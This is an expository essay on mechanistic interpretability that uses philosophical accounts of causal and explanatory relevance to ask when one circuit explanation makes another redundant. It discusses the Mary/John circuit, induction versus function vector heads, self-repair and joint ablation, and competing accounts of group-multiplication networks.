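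In the Mary and John circuit, the S-inhibition heads act mostly through the name movers, so once the name movers' output has been recorded, the S-inhibition heads add little information about the answer. But an account of the S-inhibition heads helps explain why the name movers copy Mary, so an account of the name movers does not supersede it. Before calling either account redundant, researchers have to find out whether the two describe steps on the same path, and observed probabilities alone cannot always show this.

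### Changing one thing at a time

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defends interventionism, under which X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y or its probability. This experimental test replaces the comparison of probabilities. The intervention must set X regardless of what normally determines X, affect Y only through X, and be unrelated to any other cause of Y.

This test distinguishes the barometer from the pressure. Moving the barometer's needle by hand doesn't change the chance of a storm, but lowering the pressure, if someone could do it, would raise that chance. The test also distinguishes a symptom, such as the barometer reading, from an earlier cause, such as a soldier's distance from a blast. Moving the soldier further away changes his risk of leukaemia, though not if his radiation dose is somehow kept the same. Millière and Buckner explain that a direct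 cause is one that changes the outcome when an experimenter intervenes on it and holds all the other variables fixed. Woodward would call distance a cause, but not a direct cause once dose is included among the variables.

Woodward ties explanation to what-if-things-had-been-different questions. An explanation is better if it correctly answers more of them, such as how the risk would change if the distance doubled or the dose halved. By this standard, explanation A makes explanation B redundant for a stated behaviour when A correctly answers every such question that B answers. A may not do so even if it predicts every output on ordinary prompts, because B may also predict what happens when somebody changes part of the network.

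In Harding and colleagues' formal version, a causal model gives each variable a function that determines its value, and an intervention replaces that function with a constant. Ablation and patching do much the same to a component. But if the altered sentence in a patching experiment changes both the repeated name and where it first occurs, the patch does not intervene on either one alone.

### Deleting what the derivation does not need

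In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens keeps Hempel's idea that an explanation is a derivation, but adds a procedure for removing unneeded premises. He starts with a causal model, which he defines as a set of true statements that entail the outcome by steps corresponding to an actual causal process. He then deletes statements as long as the rest still entail the outcome in this way. When no more can be deleted, the remaining statements form an explanatory kernel, and a factor makes a difference to the outcome if it appears in at least one kernel. The spell is removed because the chemistry of salt and water already entails that the salt dissolves.

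The next step is to make the remaining statements as abstract as possible. If a ten-kilogram ball breaks a window, the explanation can omit its exact weight, because any sufficiently heavy ball at that speed would also have broken the window. Strevens limits this abstraction with a requirement he calls cohesion. Without it, one could replace the statement about the ball with "either a heavy ball hit the window or a singer's voice shattered it", which still entails a broken window but combines two different causal processes.

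Deleting a statement about a head leaves the head's output unspecified, whereas ablating the head replaces its output with another value. The test for deletion is whether the answer still follows. This is hard to satisfy in a transformer because every head adds to a shared residual stream, and a large enough output from any of them could change the answer. A usable derivation would need a premise such as "the other heads' outputs stay within their normal range". The nearest experiment is to resample the head's output from many different sentences and see whether the answer ever changes. Replacing the output once with an average gives weaker evidence.

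### When either cause would have been enough

The accounts differ most clearly when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Harding and colleagues use the example of Alice, who comes back from sunny Rome with a tan. If she also went to a tanning salon, and either would have been enough to tan her, the tan is overdetermined. She would still have been tanned if she had skipped one of them. Under the simplest causal test, something is a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it, so the test wrongly counts neither as a cause of the tan.

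Now suppose she planned to visit the salon only if she came home pale. She came home tanned, so she never went. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and so prevents a backup from acting. The simple test fails here too, because without the trip to Rome, she would have got the tan at the salon.

Statistical relevance fails to identify the causes in either case. When both causes are present, each makes the other uninformative, because the tan is certain given either one. In the backup case, everyone with Alice's plan gets a tan whether or not they visit Rome, so among them visiting Rome is statistically irrelevant to having a tan, even though Rome alone caused Alice's.

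Woodward can handle both cases by letting the experimenter hold other causes fixed during the test. In the backup case, the experimenter keeps the salon visit at its actual value (it did not happen) and removes Rome. Alice is then pale, so Rome was a cause. In the overdetermination case, the experimenter has to set the salon visit to a value it did not have, which Woodward permits as long as that change alone would not have altered the outcome. Without the salon visit, Alice is still tanned because of Rome. Removing Rome as well makes her pale, so Rome counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the salon.

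Strevens reaches the same verdicts in a different way. The overdetermined case has two kernels, one containing Rome and its sunshine and the other containing the salon. A description that includes both contains more than it needs, but each factor appears in a kernel, so both made a difference. The backup case has only one kernel, because "Alice went to the salon" is false and a model can contain only true statements. The plan was real, but it did not start a process that led to the tan.

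Both patterns have close counterparts in the Mary and John circuit. The duplicate token and induction heads may be a case of overdetermination, if either kind would suffice. The backup heads for the name movers look more like preemption. In both cases the network has a spare, but that alone doesn't make the explanation of one part redundant once we have the explanation of the other. If two parts are both active and each is sufficient, Woodward and Strevens count both as relevant. A part that is only on standby helps explain what happens after damage, but it may be irrelevant to the behaviour of the intact model.

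### When is a part in the mechanism?

What a head does is part of the network's performing the task, so the head doesn't cause the performance in quite the way that Rome caused Alice's tan. Philosophers call such a part constitutively relevant. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a test for this relation called mutual manipulability. A part is relevant to what a system does if a clean intervention on the part changes what the whole does, and a clean intervention on what the whole does changes the part. If neither intervention makes a difference, the part is irrelevant. For example, damaging a mouse's hippocampus impairs its ability to navigate, and getting the mouse to navigate changes activity in the hippocampus.

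Each condition excludes something that the other would allow. The position-only connection in Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer meets the first condition but not the second, because no change of prompt could alter what it carries. The information that a probe finds may meet only the second, because it may vary with the prompt but have no effect on the answer.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive Relevance, Mutual Manipulability, and Fat-Handedness*, object that the second intervention is impossible on Woodward's own terms. Whatever makes the mouse start navigating must also change some of its neurons. Its navigating does not cause that change, because the activity of the neurons is part of the navigating. The intervention therefore changes the neurons by a route other than the one it is supposed to test. They call such an intervention fat-handed.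 If we relax the rule to allow it, the intervention may also change side effects, such as blood flow, which would then look like parts of the mechanism. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest treating relevance as an inference to the best explanation. If nobody can change the whole without changing some of its parts, the best explanation is that those parts make it up.

Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021). They accept that Craver's original formulation needed changing, but argue that the experiments behind it are sound. Researchers put the mouse in a maze, which changes the input, and record from the hippocampus. They don't intervene on the mouse's navigating as a whole. In a separate experiment, they change the hippocampus and measure the behaviour. If the two experiments concern the same activity in the same part,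 they show that this activity lies causally between the input and the behaviour. On the revised account, constitutive relevance consists in this causal position, which ordinary causal experiments can establish.

The reply fits neural networks well, because the prompt and the logits are a clear input and output. The requirement that both experiments concern the same activity also has some merit. For example, the duplicate token and induction heads are part of the mechanism because they carry information about position, so an account in which they pass on the name is wrong about their role.

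Almost every head in a transformer reads information that depends on the prompt and adds to the residual stream, which feeds the logits. Many heads will therefore lie on a path from input to output but have only tiny effects. Researchers have to choose how large an effect a head must have to count as part of a circuit.

### What would it take to call a circuit redundant?

Suppose one team explains GPT-2 small's choice of Mary with circuit A, in which the duplicate token heads detect the repeated name. Another team publishes circuit B, in which the induction heads do so, and the rest of the two circuits is the same. The first team then says that A makes B redundant. What they would have to show depends on the account of relevance:

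| Account | What must be true of the induction heads |
|---|---|
| Statistical relevance | Among prompts on which A's signal is the same, their signal never changes the probability of the answer |
| Van Fraassen's comparison | The same, and A's signal still matters once theirs is known, with both circuits answering one question |
| Woodward's interventions | No change to them alters the answer, even when the duplicate token heads are fixed at other values |
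| Strevens's deletion | No kernel for the answer includes them |
| Craver, Glennan and Povich's betweenness | They do not lie on any causal path from the prompt to the answer |

The statistical tests will often be inconclusive, because two sets of heads that reliably detect the same thing will nearly always agree. The team would have to construct prompts on which the two sets' signals differ, and even then it could not rule out that one set feeds the other.

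Ablating the induction heads and finding no change in the answer would not satisfy Woodward's test either. The duplicate token heads may be enough to produce the answer without them, as Rome was enough without the salon. The team would also have to check whether the induction heads make a difference when the duplicate token heads are disabled. If they do, the team must still find out whether the induction heads were contributing in the intact model or only took over when the others were disabled, as in the two versions of Alice's tan.

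A high faithfulness score for A is not enough to answer this question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, in which an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, in which its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. Explanatory faithfulness is better evidence that the process A describes takes place. But if the comparison covers only the parts of the network that A mentions, A's steps could match the activations while the induction heads do the same job in parallel. On Strevens's account, A and B would then both be good explanations, and A would not need to mention B.

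The verdict also depends on how precisely the team describes the behaviour. If they want to explain why Mary's logit is higher than John's, A may entail that without the induction heads. If they want to explain why the average difference is 3.56, the derivation has to include even a head that contributes 1% of it.

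## How can an experiment show that one mechanism leaves another nothing to explain?

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. After "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a capable model continues with "late", even though the prompt doesn't name the task and the model's weights haven't changed. Researchers first attributed this ability to induction heads, and later to function vector heads. A 2025 study of twelve models removed each kind of head while leaving the other intact. The results support the function vector explanation, but they don't yet show that induction heads are redundant.

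### Induction heads and function vector heads

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later reaches "Harry" again. The mechanism has two steps:

1. An earlier head adds to each position a record of the token just before it, so the position of "Potter" now carries the information that "Harry" came before.
2. At the second "Harry", the induction head attends to the position that carries this record and raises the logit of "Potter".

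To find such heads, researchers give the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. Because the text is meaningless, a head can't score well by following grammar or topic. The induction score is

S = Σ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁),

where a is the attention that the head pays, from the second copy of token i, to the token that followed the first copy. Researchers average this over many random sequences and scale it to lie between 0 and 1.

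A function vector head carries a compact representation of the task itself, such as "give the opposite". Its score comes from a patching experiment:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts for one task, say antonyms.
2. Shuffle the answers in some antonym prompts ("hot: short, tall: cold"), so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace the head's output with the average, and measure how much more strongly the model favours the correct answer.

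If the correct answer recovers, later components evidently use the head's output to determine which task to do. Most models even perform the task when researchers add the summed outputs of several such heads to a prompt with no useful examples.

### Removing one kind and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, scored every head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads on each score to represent each kind. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. The top 2% is only one head in the smallest model, which has 48 heads, and about 20 in a model with 1,024.

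Although few heads belong to both sets, the two scores are correlated. In most of the models, the function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high for function vector score. In a model with 1,024 heads, a typical function vector head would therefore be among the 100 or so with the highest induction scores. Removing the top 20% of heads by induction score, about 205 heads, will also remove many function vector heads.

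Yin and Steinhardt first ran the ablations without correcting for this. They replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of the heads with their averages and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. Removing function vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, but removing induction heads still did more than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the damage from removing function vector heads and from removing induction heads became similar.

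They then repeated the experiment using ablation with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and when they removed function vector heads, they skipped any in the top 2% for induction. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

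These results seem to contradict the 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues that made induction heads the leading explanation of in-context learning, but that study used a different metric, token-loss difference. This is the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, where loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A large difference means that the model predicts much better with more text to go on. Yin and Steinhardt found that on this metric, in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads, though the gap shrank as models grew.

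It is easy to read too much into the reversal, because the metric is the difference between the losses at two token positions. Suppose that removing function vector heads raises the loss by 0.30 at the 50th token and by 0.32 at the 500th, while removing induction heads raises it by 0.05 and 0.15. The function vector heads matter more at both positions, but removing them changes the metric by only 0.02, compared with 0.10 for the induction heads.

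Something like this happens in a real model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exclusion experiment on models of about 3 billion parameters and found the same reversal between the two metrics. It also measured the damage at each token position after removing 9% of the heads. Beyond the first few tokens, the damage from removing function vector heads levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. Even so, function vector heads remained more important for predicting later tokens in the conventionally trained model. So induction heads explain more of why prediction improves along a text, but not necessarily more of how well the model predicts later tokens.

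### What the exclusion test leaves open

The comparison slightly favoured function vector heads. A head gets a high function vector score by improving answers to prompts with examples, which is very close to the ability under test, whereas it gets a high induction score just by attending to certain positions in random text. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for scoring the heads and for testing the ablations, so the result isn't circular. The more important finding is that removing induction heads was no worse than removing random ones, and the difference in scoring doesn't explain that.

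A bigger problem is how to credit the heads that belong to both kinds. Suppose that removing induction heads lowers accuracy by 20 points without exclusion and by 5 points with it, the same as removing random heads. The other 15 points depend on heads that score high on both measures. Exclusion isolates what each kind contributes on its own and assigns this shared part to neither. Yin and Steinhardt attribute it to the function vector side, which is reasonable, since heads with only that property matter and heads with only the other do not. But ablation removes everything a head does, so it can't show which of the head's two behaviours helped, or whether the head needed both.

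The 2% cutoff also makes one half of the result stronger than the other. With exclusion, ablating induction heads still removes some heads with fairly high function vector scores, yet it does no more harm than chance, which makes that finding more convincing. Ablating function vector heads also removes many heads with fairly high induction scores, so the damage may not come from function vectors alone.

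The history of the heads complicates the matter further. Yin and Steinhardt examined seven of the models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function vector scores rose. None of the final induction heads had started out as function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures:

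- Induction is a stepping stone that the network replaces with something better. This fits the one-way traffic, though some function vector heads never had high induction scores.
- Function vector heads combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt object that heads with low induction scores should then matter less than they do.

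Even if the first conjecture is right, a mechanism that replaces another during training does not necessarily supersede it as an explanation. Accuracy on tasks with examples began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, well before function vector heads appeared. Explaining how the model acquired the ability may therefore require induction heads, even if explaining the finished model does not. Ablating heads in the finished model can't settle this. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop.

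Later work suggests that induction heads can matter more than earlier experiments indicated. Kapl and colleagues compared a conventional model with two unusual ones, one that grew by duplicating its own layers and one that ran the same block of layers twice. When they removed a large share of the induction heads but spared the top function vector heads, accuracy on tasks with examples fell further in the unusual models than in the conventional one. Function vector heads still mattered more than induction heads in all three. The finding that induction heads contribute almost nothing may therefore hold only for models trained in the usual way.

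Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, divide the ability differently, between heads that identify the set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", and heads that pick the right one. The strongest 10% of induction heads ranked on average at about the top 20% for identifying the possible answers, but only at about the top 50% for choosing between them. This gives induction heads a plausible role in classification tasks. Yang, Cho and Inoue say their result echoes a strong overlap that Yin and Steinhardt found between induction and function vector heads, but Yin and Steinhardt actually found correlated scores and very little overlap among the top-scoring heads.

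The two labels may not be exclusive, because "induction" describes how a head finds what to attend to and "function vector" describes what it passes on. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, and found heads that are arranged much like an induction circuit but pass on the function "add one" instead of a token. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter model has heads, distinct from standard induction heads, that continue abstract patterns such as ABA whatever tokens fill the places. If such heads count as performing induction, the exclusion result applies only to literal induction, which repeats tokens.

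Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, show how much the effect of an ablation can depend on the task. They distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. In Llama 2, removing the token heads ruined the copying of nonsense, and removing the concept heads damaged translation. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, so a researcher who tested only English copying might have concluded that neither kind of head mattered.

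### Self-repair

Little change after an ablation is weak evidence that the removed part does nothing, because self-repair can hide the loss, as it does in the Mary and John circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was knocked out in a model recalling facts, another attention layer's effect increased and compensated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing two changes. A head's direct effect is the amount that its output itself adds to the correct token's logit. If nothing later in the network responds to the ablation, the logit should fall by exactly that amount. So

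self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but it was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, and the prediction improved.

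Some of this repair involves no backup. Before a model computes its logits, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this accounts for 30% of the repair. Another source is erasure. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later component subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The ablation understates the first component's contribution, even though no other component has replaced it.

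*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of the Mary and John circuit, which has real backups. On the paper's prompts, GPT-2 small favoured the right name by 2.57 logits. Removing the three main name mover heads reduced this margin by only 0.28, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The backups already contributed in the intact model, but their importance was hard to see until the name movers were removed.

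Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup head with no effect while the main heads are working can look exactly like a head with no function, however carefully a researcher examines each head in the intact model. They instead rank heads by how much their ablation effect grows once the main heads are removed. This ranking put a known backup above a non-backup head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not expose the backups, so the growth depended on which heads were removed. Evidence from other circuits is weaker. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

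"Backup" suggests a spare that switches on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute this picture. Instead of deleting a component's signal, they turned it down in steps, from its normal value to neutral and on to its opposite. A spare should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then come on. They found that the later components' contributions mostly followed a straight line,

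E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the signal (1 is normal, 0 neutral and −1 reversed), "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed slope. A component with a negative slope, which they call a counterweight, contributes more as the signal weakens. In the Mary and John circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

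Most of their evidence comes from one task, judging statements true or false, and the line holds only within the normal range of the signal. But it fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups' response grew as they removed more of the name movers. A backup may always do whatever share of the work is left, rather than start working only when the name movers fail.

### Why a claim of redundancy needs joint ablation

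Suppose a model can use two mechanisms, A and B, for a task. Researchers measure its accuracy with everything intact, without A, without B and without both. Here are three invented results:

| Condition | Either is enough | B is redundant | Both are minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Without A | 88% | 40% | 88% |
| Without B | 88% | 90% | 88% |
| Without both | 10% | 40% | 86% |

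The "Either is enough" and "Both are minor" columns differ only in the last row. A team that removed one mechanism at a time would see accuracy fall by 2 points for each mechanism in both cases, and might report that neither mattered. But in the "Either is enough" column, A and B together account for nearly all of the model's accuracy. Removing B lowers accuracy by 2 points while A is present (90 − 88) and by 78 points once A is gone (88 − 10).

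In the "B is redundant" column, removing B makes no difference whether A is intact or disabled. Researchers have to show both results before saying that A leaves B nothing to explain, and the second requires ablating A and B together. "No difference" should mean a loss no greater than that from removing the same number of random components, because any large ablation does some damage. Ablating A must also leave accuracy above the level of guessing, because otherwise removing B could hardly lower it further.

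Joint ablation also distinguishes a backup from an eraser. In the example of erasure above, removing the component that adds 1 lowers the logit by 0.3, and removing both components also lowers it by 0.3. With a backup, removing both components lowers the logit far more than removing either one alone.

It does not show whether B was already contributing in the intact model (overdetermination) or began to contribute only when A was removed (a backup cause). To find out, researchers can remove A while holding B's output at its normal value. If accuracy stays at 88%, B's normal output was already enough. If accuracy falls, B's response to the loss of A was contributing. Gong and colleagues ran this test on the eight backup heads, and freezing them caused a further loss of 0.57 logits, so at least part of the repair came from the heads' response.

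Joint ablation is also not enough on its own. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, separated candidate function vector heads into "writers", which support the correct answer, and "cancellers", which suppress it. In one model and task, removing the writers lowered the model's preference for the correct answer by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups barely changed it. With only the joint ablation, the heads would have seemed irrelevant, so the experiment has to measure the model intact, without each group, and without both. Other groups of heads that seem to do nothing when removed together could also contain members with opposing effects.

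Each further mechanism doubles the number of combinations, so a complete test soon becomes impractical. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, offer a method that needs less computation. They classify connections by how they combine: in an AND gate every input is necessary, in an OR gate any one is enough, and in an ADDER gate the inputs add up. Their method both corrupts inputs in a clean run and restores them in a corrupted run, because only restoring finds every input of an OR gate. Restoring one part is in effect a joint ablation of everything else. Since a faithful circuit needs only one input from each OR gate, two teams looking for small circuits could each publish a different input to the same gate and each find that theirs was enough.

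When researchers don't know what the second mechanism might be, they can remove the first circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that track whether a word refers to something alive. In all four models, the second search found almost nothing that could do the task. This is decent evidence against a compact backup circuit, though the paper acknowledges that a backup could be spread over many connections or show up only on different data.

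Yin and Steinhardt's experiment supplies part of what the rule requires. With the top function vector heads in place, removing induction heads lowers the larger models' accuracy no more than removing random heads does. The remaining test is to disable the function vector heads first, and then compare the effect of removing induction heads with that of removing random ones. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that other components don't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads, which makes a hidden backup less likely but doesn't replace the test. If removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random ones, induction heads would be redundant for accuracy on tasks with examples, in conventionally trained models above a billion parameters. They would still help to explain why those models predict later tokens better than earlier ones. Until someone runs that test, the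 evidence only narrows the scope of the older explanation.

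## Can a new explanation absorb two older ones?

The exclusion experiments didn't show that the induction-head explanation follows from the newer one. Research on much smaller networks came closer to showing that older explanations follow from a newer one. Two teams studied networks that had learned to multiply elements of a finite group, and attributed different algorithms to them. A third team then found a fuller pattern in the weights, which implies the main observations of both earlier teams.

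### Multiplying permutations

A permutation rearranges objects, for example by swapping the ones in places 1 and 2. Five objects in a row have 120 permutations. Doing one permutation and then another gives another permutation, called their product. The product xy means doing y first and then x. A set with an operation like this is a group if one element changes nothing (the identity), every element can be undone, and the bracketing of a chain of products doesn't matter. The group of permutations of five objects is called S₅.

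The networks in the dispute take two permutations, x and y, and give each of the 120 possible answers a logit. They have a single hidden layer, with 128 neurons in the later experiments. Each neuron has one number for every possible x and another for every possible y. It adds the two numbers for the current inputs and replaces a negative sum with zero, an operation called ReLU. The logit of a candidate answer z is then

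logit(z) = bias(z) + Σ uᵢ(z) · ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)],

where i runs over the neurons, l and r are the left and right numbers, and u is an output weight for each candidate. An explanation has to describe the pattern in l, r and u and say why it produces the right answer. The two earlier teams described the pattern with different pieces of mathematics.

One piece is the coset. Of the 120 permutations in S₅, 24 leave the object in place 5 where it is. The product of any two of these also leaves it there, so the 24 form a smaller group inside S₅, called a subgroup. Sorting all 120 permutations by where they move the object in place 5 gives five blocks of 24, which are cosets of the subgroup. A second set of cosets comes from sorting by which object ends up in place 5. S₅ has 156 subgroups, each with its own cosets.

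The other piece is the representation, which assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the permutations. For example, each permutation can be assigned the 5 × 5 matrix that rearranges a list of five numbers in that way. Rearranging a list never changes its total, so these matrices act separately on the average of the list and on the differences from the average. The differences add up to zero and form a four-dimensional space that doesn't split any further. The 4 × 4 matrices that act on this space are therefore an irreducible representation, known as the standard one. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, including the standard one and the sign, which is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others.

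### Composition by representations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks work with these matrices directly. Writing ρ for a representation, their algorithm has three steps:

1. Convert x and y to the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(xy).
3. For each candidate z, multiply ρ(xy) by the matrix that undoes z, and use the trace of the result (the sum of its diagonal entries) as the logit.

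The trace is largest when z is the right answer. For the standard representation, it equals the number of objects that xy and z put in the same place, minus one, so it is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other.

Chughtai and colleagues drew their evidence mainly from one network trained on S₅. The traces of the standard and sign representations together explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. Its input embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, the number needed for a 4 × 4 matrix and a single number. Removing the parts that the algorithm treats as noise did not hurt performance and often improved it. The algorithm also included an earlier account of modular addition as a special case. Networks trained from different random starting points used different representations, but they found the same algorithm in each.

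They didn't explain how a layer of neurons carries out the second step, multiplying matrices, when each neuron can only add two numbers and set negative sums to zero.

### Coset concentration

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that a neuron's left numbers took only a few distinct values, and that the value depended only on which coset of some subgroup the permutation belonged to. The ratio of the variation within cosets to the overall variation was below 1 for more than 99.2% of neurons in 228 networks, and usually below one in a million.

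One of their examples is a neuron with these values:

| k | Left number, if x moves the object in place k to place 1 | Right number, if y moves the object in place 5 to place k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

Suppose y moves the object in place 5 to place 2, and x then moves the object in place 2 to place 1. The product xy moves the object in place 5 to place 1, and the neuron's sum is 2 − 2 = 0. The sum is zero exactly when the two moves link up like this. A positive sum therefore means the right answer does not move the object in place 5 to place 1, and the output weights favour candidates that don't. A negative sum means the same, but ReLU discards it, so the network needs more neurons to cover those cases. Neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing place are enough to identify the permutation.

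Stander and colleagues argued that this explained the earlier evidence better than matrix multiplication did. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where it is multiplication by 1 or −1. They argued that the logits matched the traces because the network was in effect counting the cosets that xy and z share. With the cosets described above, that count is the number of objects the two permutations put in the same place, which equals the trace of the standard representation plus one, so the logits of a network that counted cosets would look like those of a network that computed traces.

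This account had gaps too. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that many choices of left and right numbers sum to zero at the right times, but some would work badly because the sum is also close to zero at the wrong times. The account's requirement on the output weights was just as loose, and it did not mention the bias. It also didn't explain why each neuron used a single irreducible representation, since a function can be constant on cosets and still mix several. For example, the function that is 1 on the permutations that keep the object in place 5 fixed and 0 on the rest mixes the standard representation with the trivial one (which assigns 1 to everything).

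### Five vectors in four dimensions

Wu and colleagues found the missing structure by asking which combinations of matrix entries each neuron uses. They call a set of vectors a ρ-set if the matrices of a representation ρ only rearrange the vectors within it. The easiest example to picture comes from permutations of four objects. Each permutation corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron, which rearranges the four arrows from its centre to its corners. The team could extract such a tetrahedron from the weights of a trained network.

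For S₅ and the standard representation, the ρ-set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. To get the vector bₖ, take a list with 1 in place k and 0 elsewhere, and subtract 1/5 from every entry. If a permutation g moves the object in place 5 to place k, then ρ(g) turns b₅ into bₖ. Now fix another vector a, whose entries add up to zero, and consider the function

f(g) = a · ρ(g)b₅,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. There are 120 permutations, but ρ(g)b₅ is always one of five vectors. So f takes at most five values, one for each coset of 24 permutations, as Stander and colleagues observed. It is also a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g), which is the property that Chughtai and colleagues had observed.

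With a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), f takes the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Reversing their signs gives the right-hand column of the table above, and the same a with b₁ gives the left-hand column. The coset neuron is therefore an instance of the new formula.

Wu and colleagues prove that the match is general. A function on the group has the form a · ρ(g)b, with b taken from a ρ-set, if and only if it is constant on the cosets of a subgroup and uses a single irreducible representation. Neither property is enough alone. For example, the trace of the standard representation uses one representation but isn't constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup, because it reaches its highest value only at the identity. For one set of input numbers of one neuron, the new description is therefore equivalent to the two older ones combined.

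What it adds is how the numbers fit together. In the full circuit, every pair of vectors b and b′ from the ρ-set has a neuron, or several that act as one, with

l(x) = b · ρ(x)a,  r(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′,  u(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′,

up to scaling. All the pairs share the same a and carry equal weight.

This is enough to show why the network gets the right answer. With the five vectors above, there are 25 neurons, one for each pair of starting and finishing places. A neuron's output weight is −4/5 for candidates that make its move and 1/5 for the rest. Each candidate makes five moves, so five neurons have negative weights for it. For the right answer, these are the five neurons whose sums are zero, so every active neuron raises its logit. The active neurons' outputs add up to 40, which gives the right answer a logit of 8. For a wrong answer, at least one of the five neurons with negative weights is active,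 and the logit is never more than 6.

Changing the inputs only shuffles these values among the neurons, so the right answer scores 2 above the next highest for all 14,400 pairs of inputs. Wu and colleagues call this symmetry bi-equivariance. It requires *a* to be the same for every neuron and no pair to be missing. The older accounts required neither condition.

The formula also shows what was right about composition by representations. Wu and colleagues show that the logit measures how closely the matrix for x⁻¹zy⁻¹ matches a fixed matrix Z, which depends on a and the ρ-set. (x⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes x.) If Z were the identity matrix, this measure would be the trace, and the network would be doing what Chughtai and colleagues described. In the worked example, Z is not the identity. Swapping any two objects in the right answer gives a wrong answer with a trace of 2, but its logit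 can range from 0 to 6, depending on the swap. So the trace approximates the logits, but the circuit computes something else, which fits the imperfect correlation in the original experiment.

The new account also explains why, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, networks learn the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one, the standard multiplied by the sign. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Across all the representations of S₅, how often networks learn a representation follows the size of its smallest ρ-set rather than its dimension.

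### An explanation as a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts with a method from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The method is based on the idea that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. The proof is a program that reads the weights and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A better explanation should give a higher minimum, a shorter calculation, or both.

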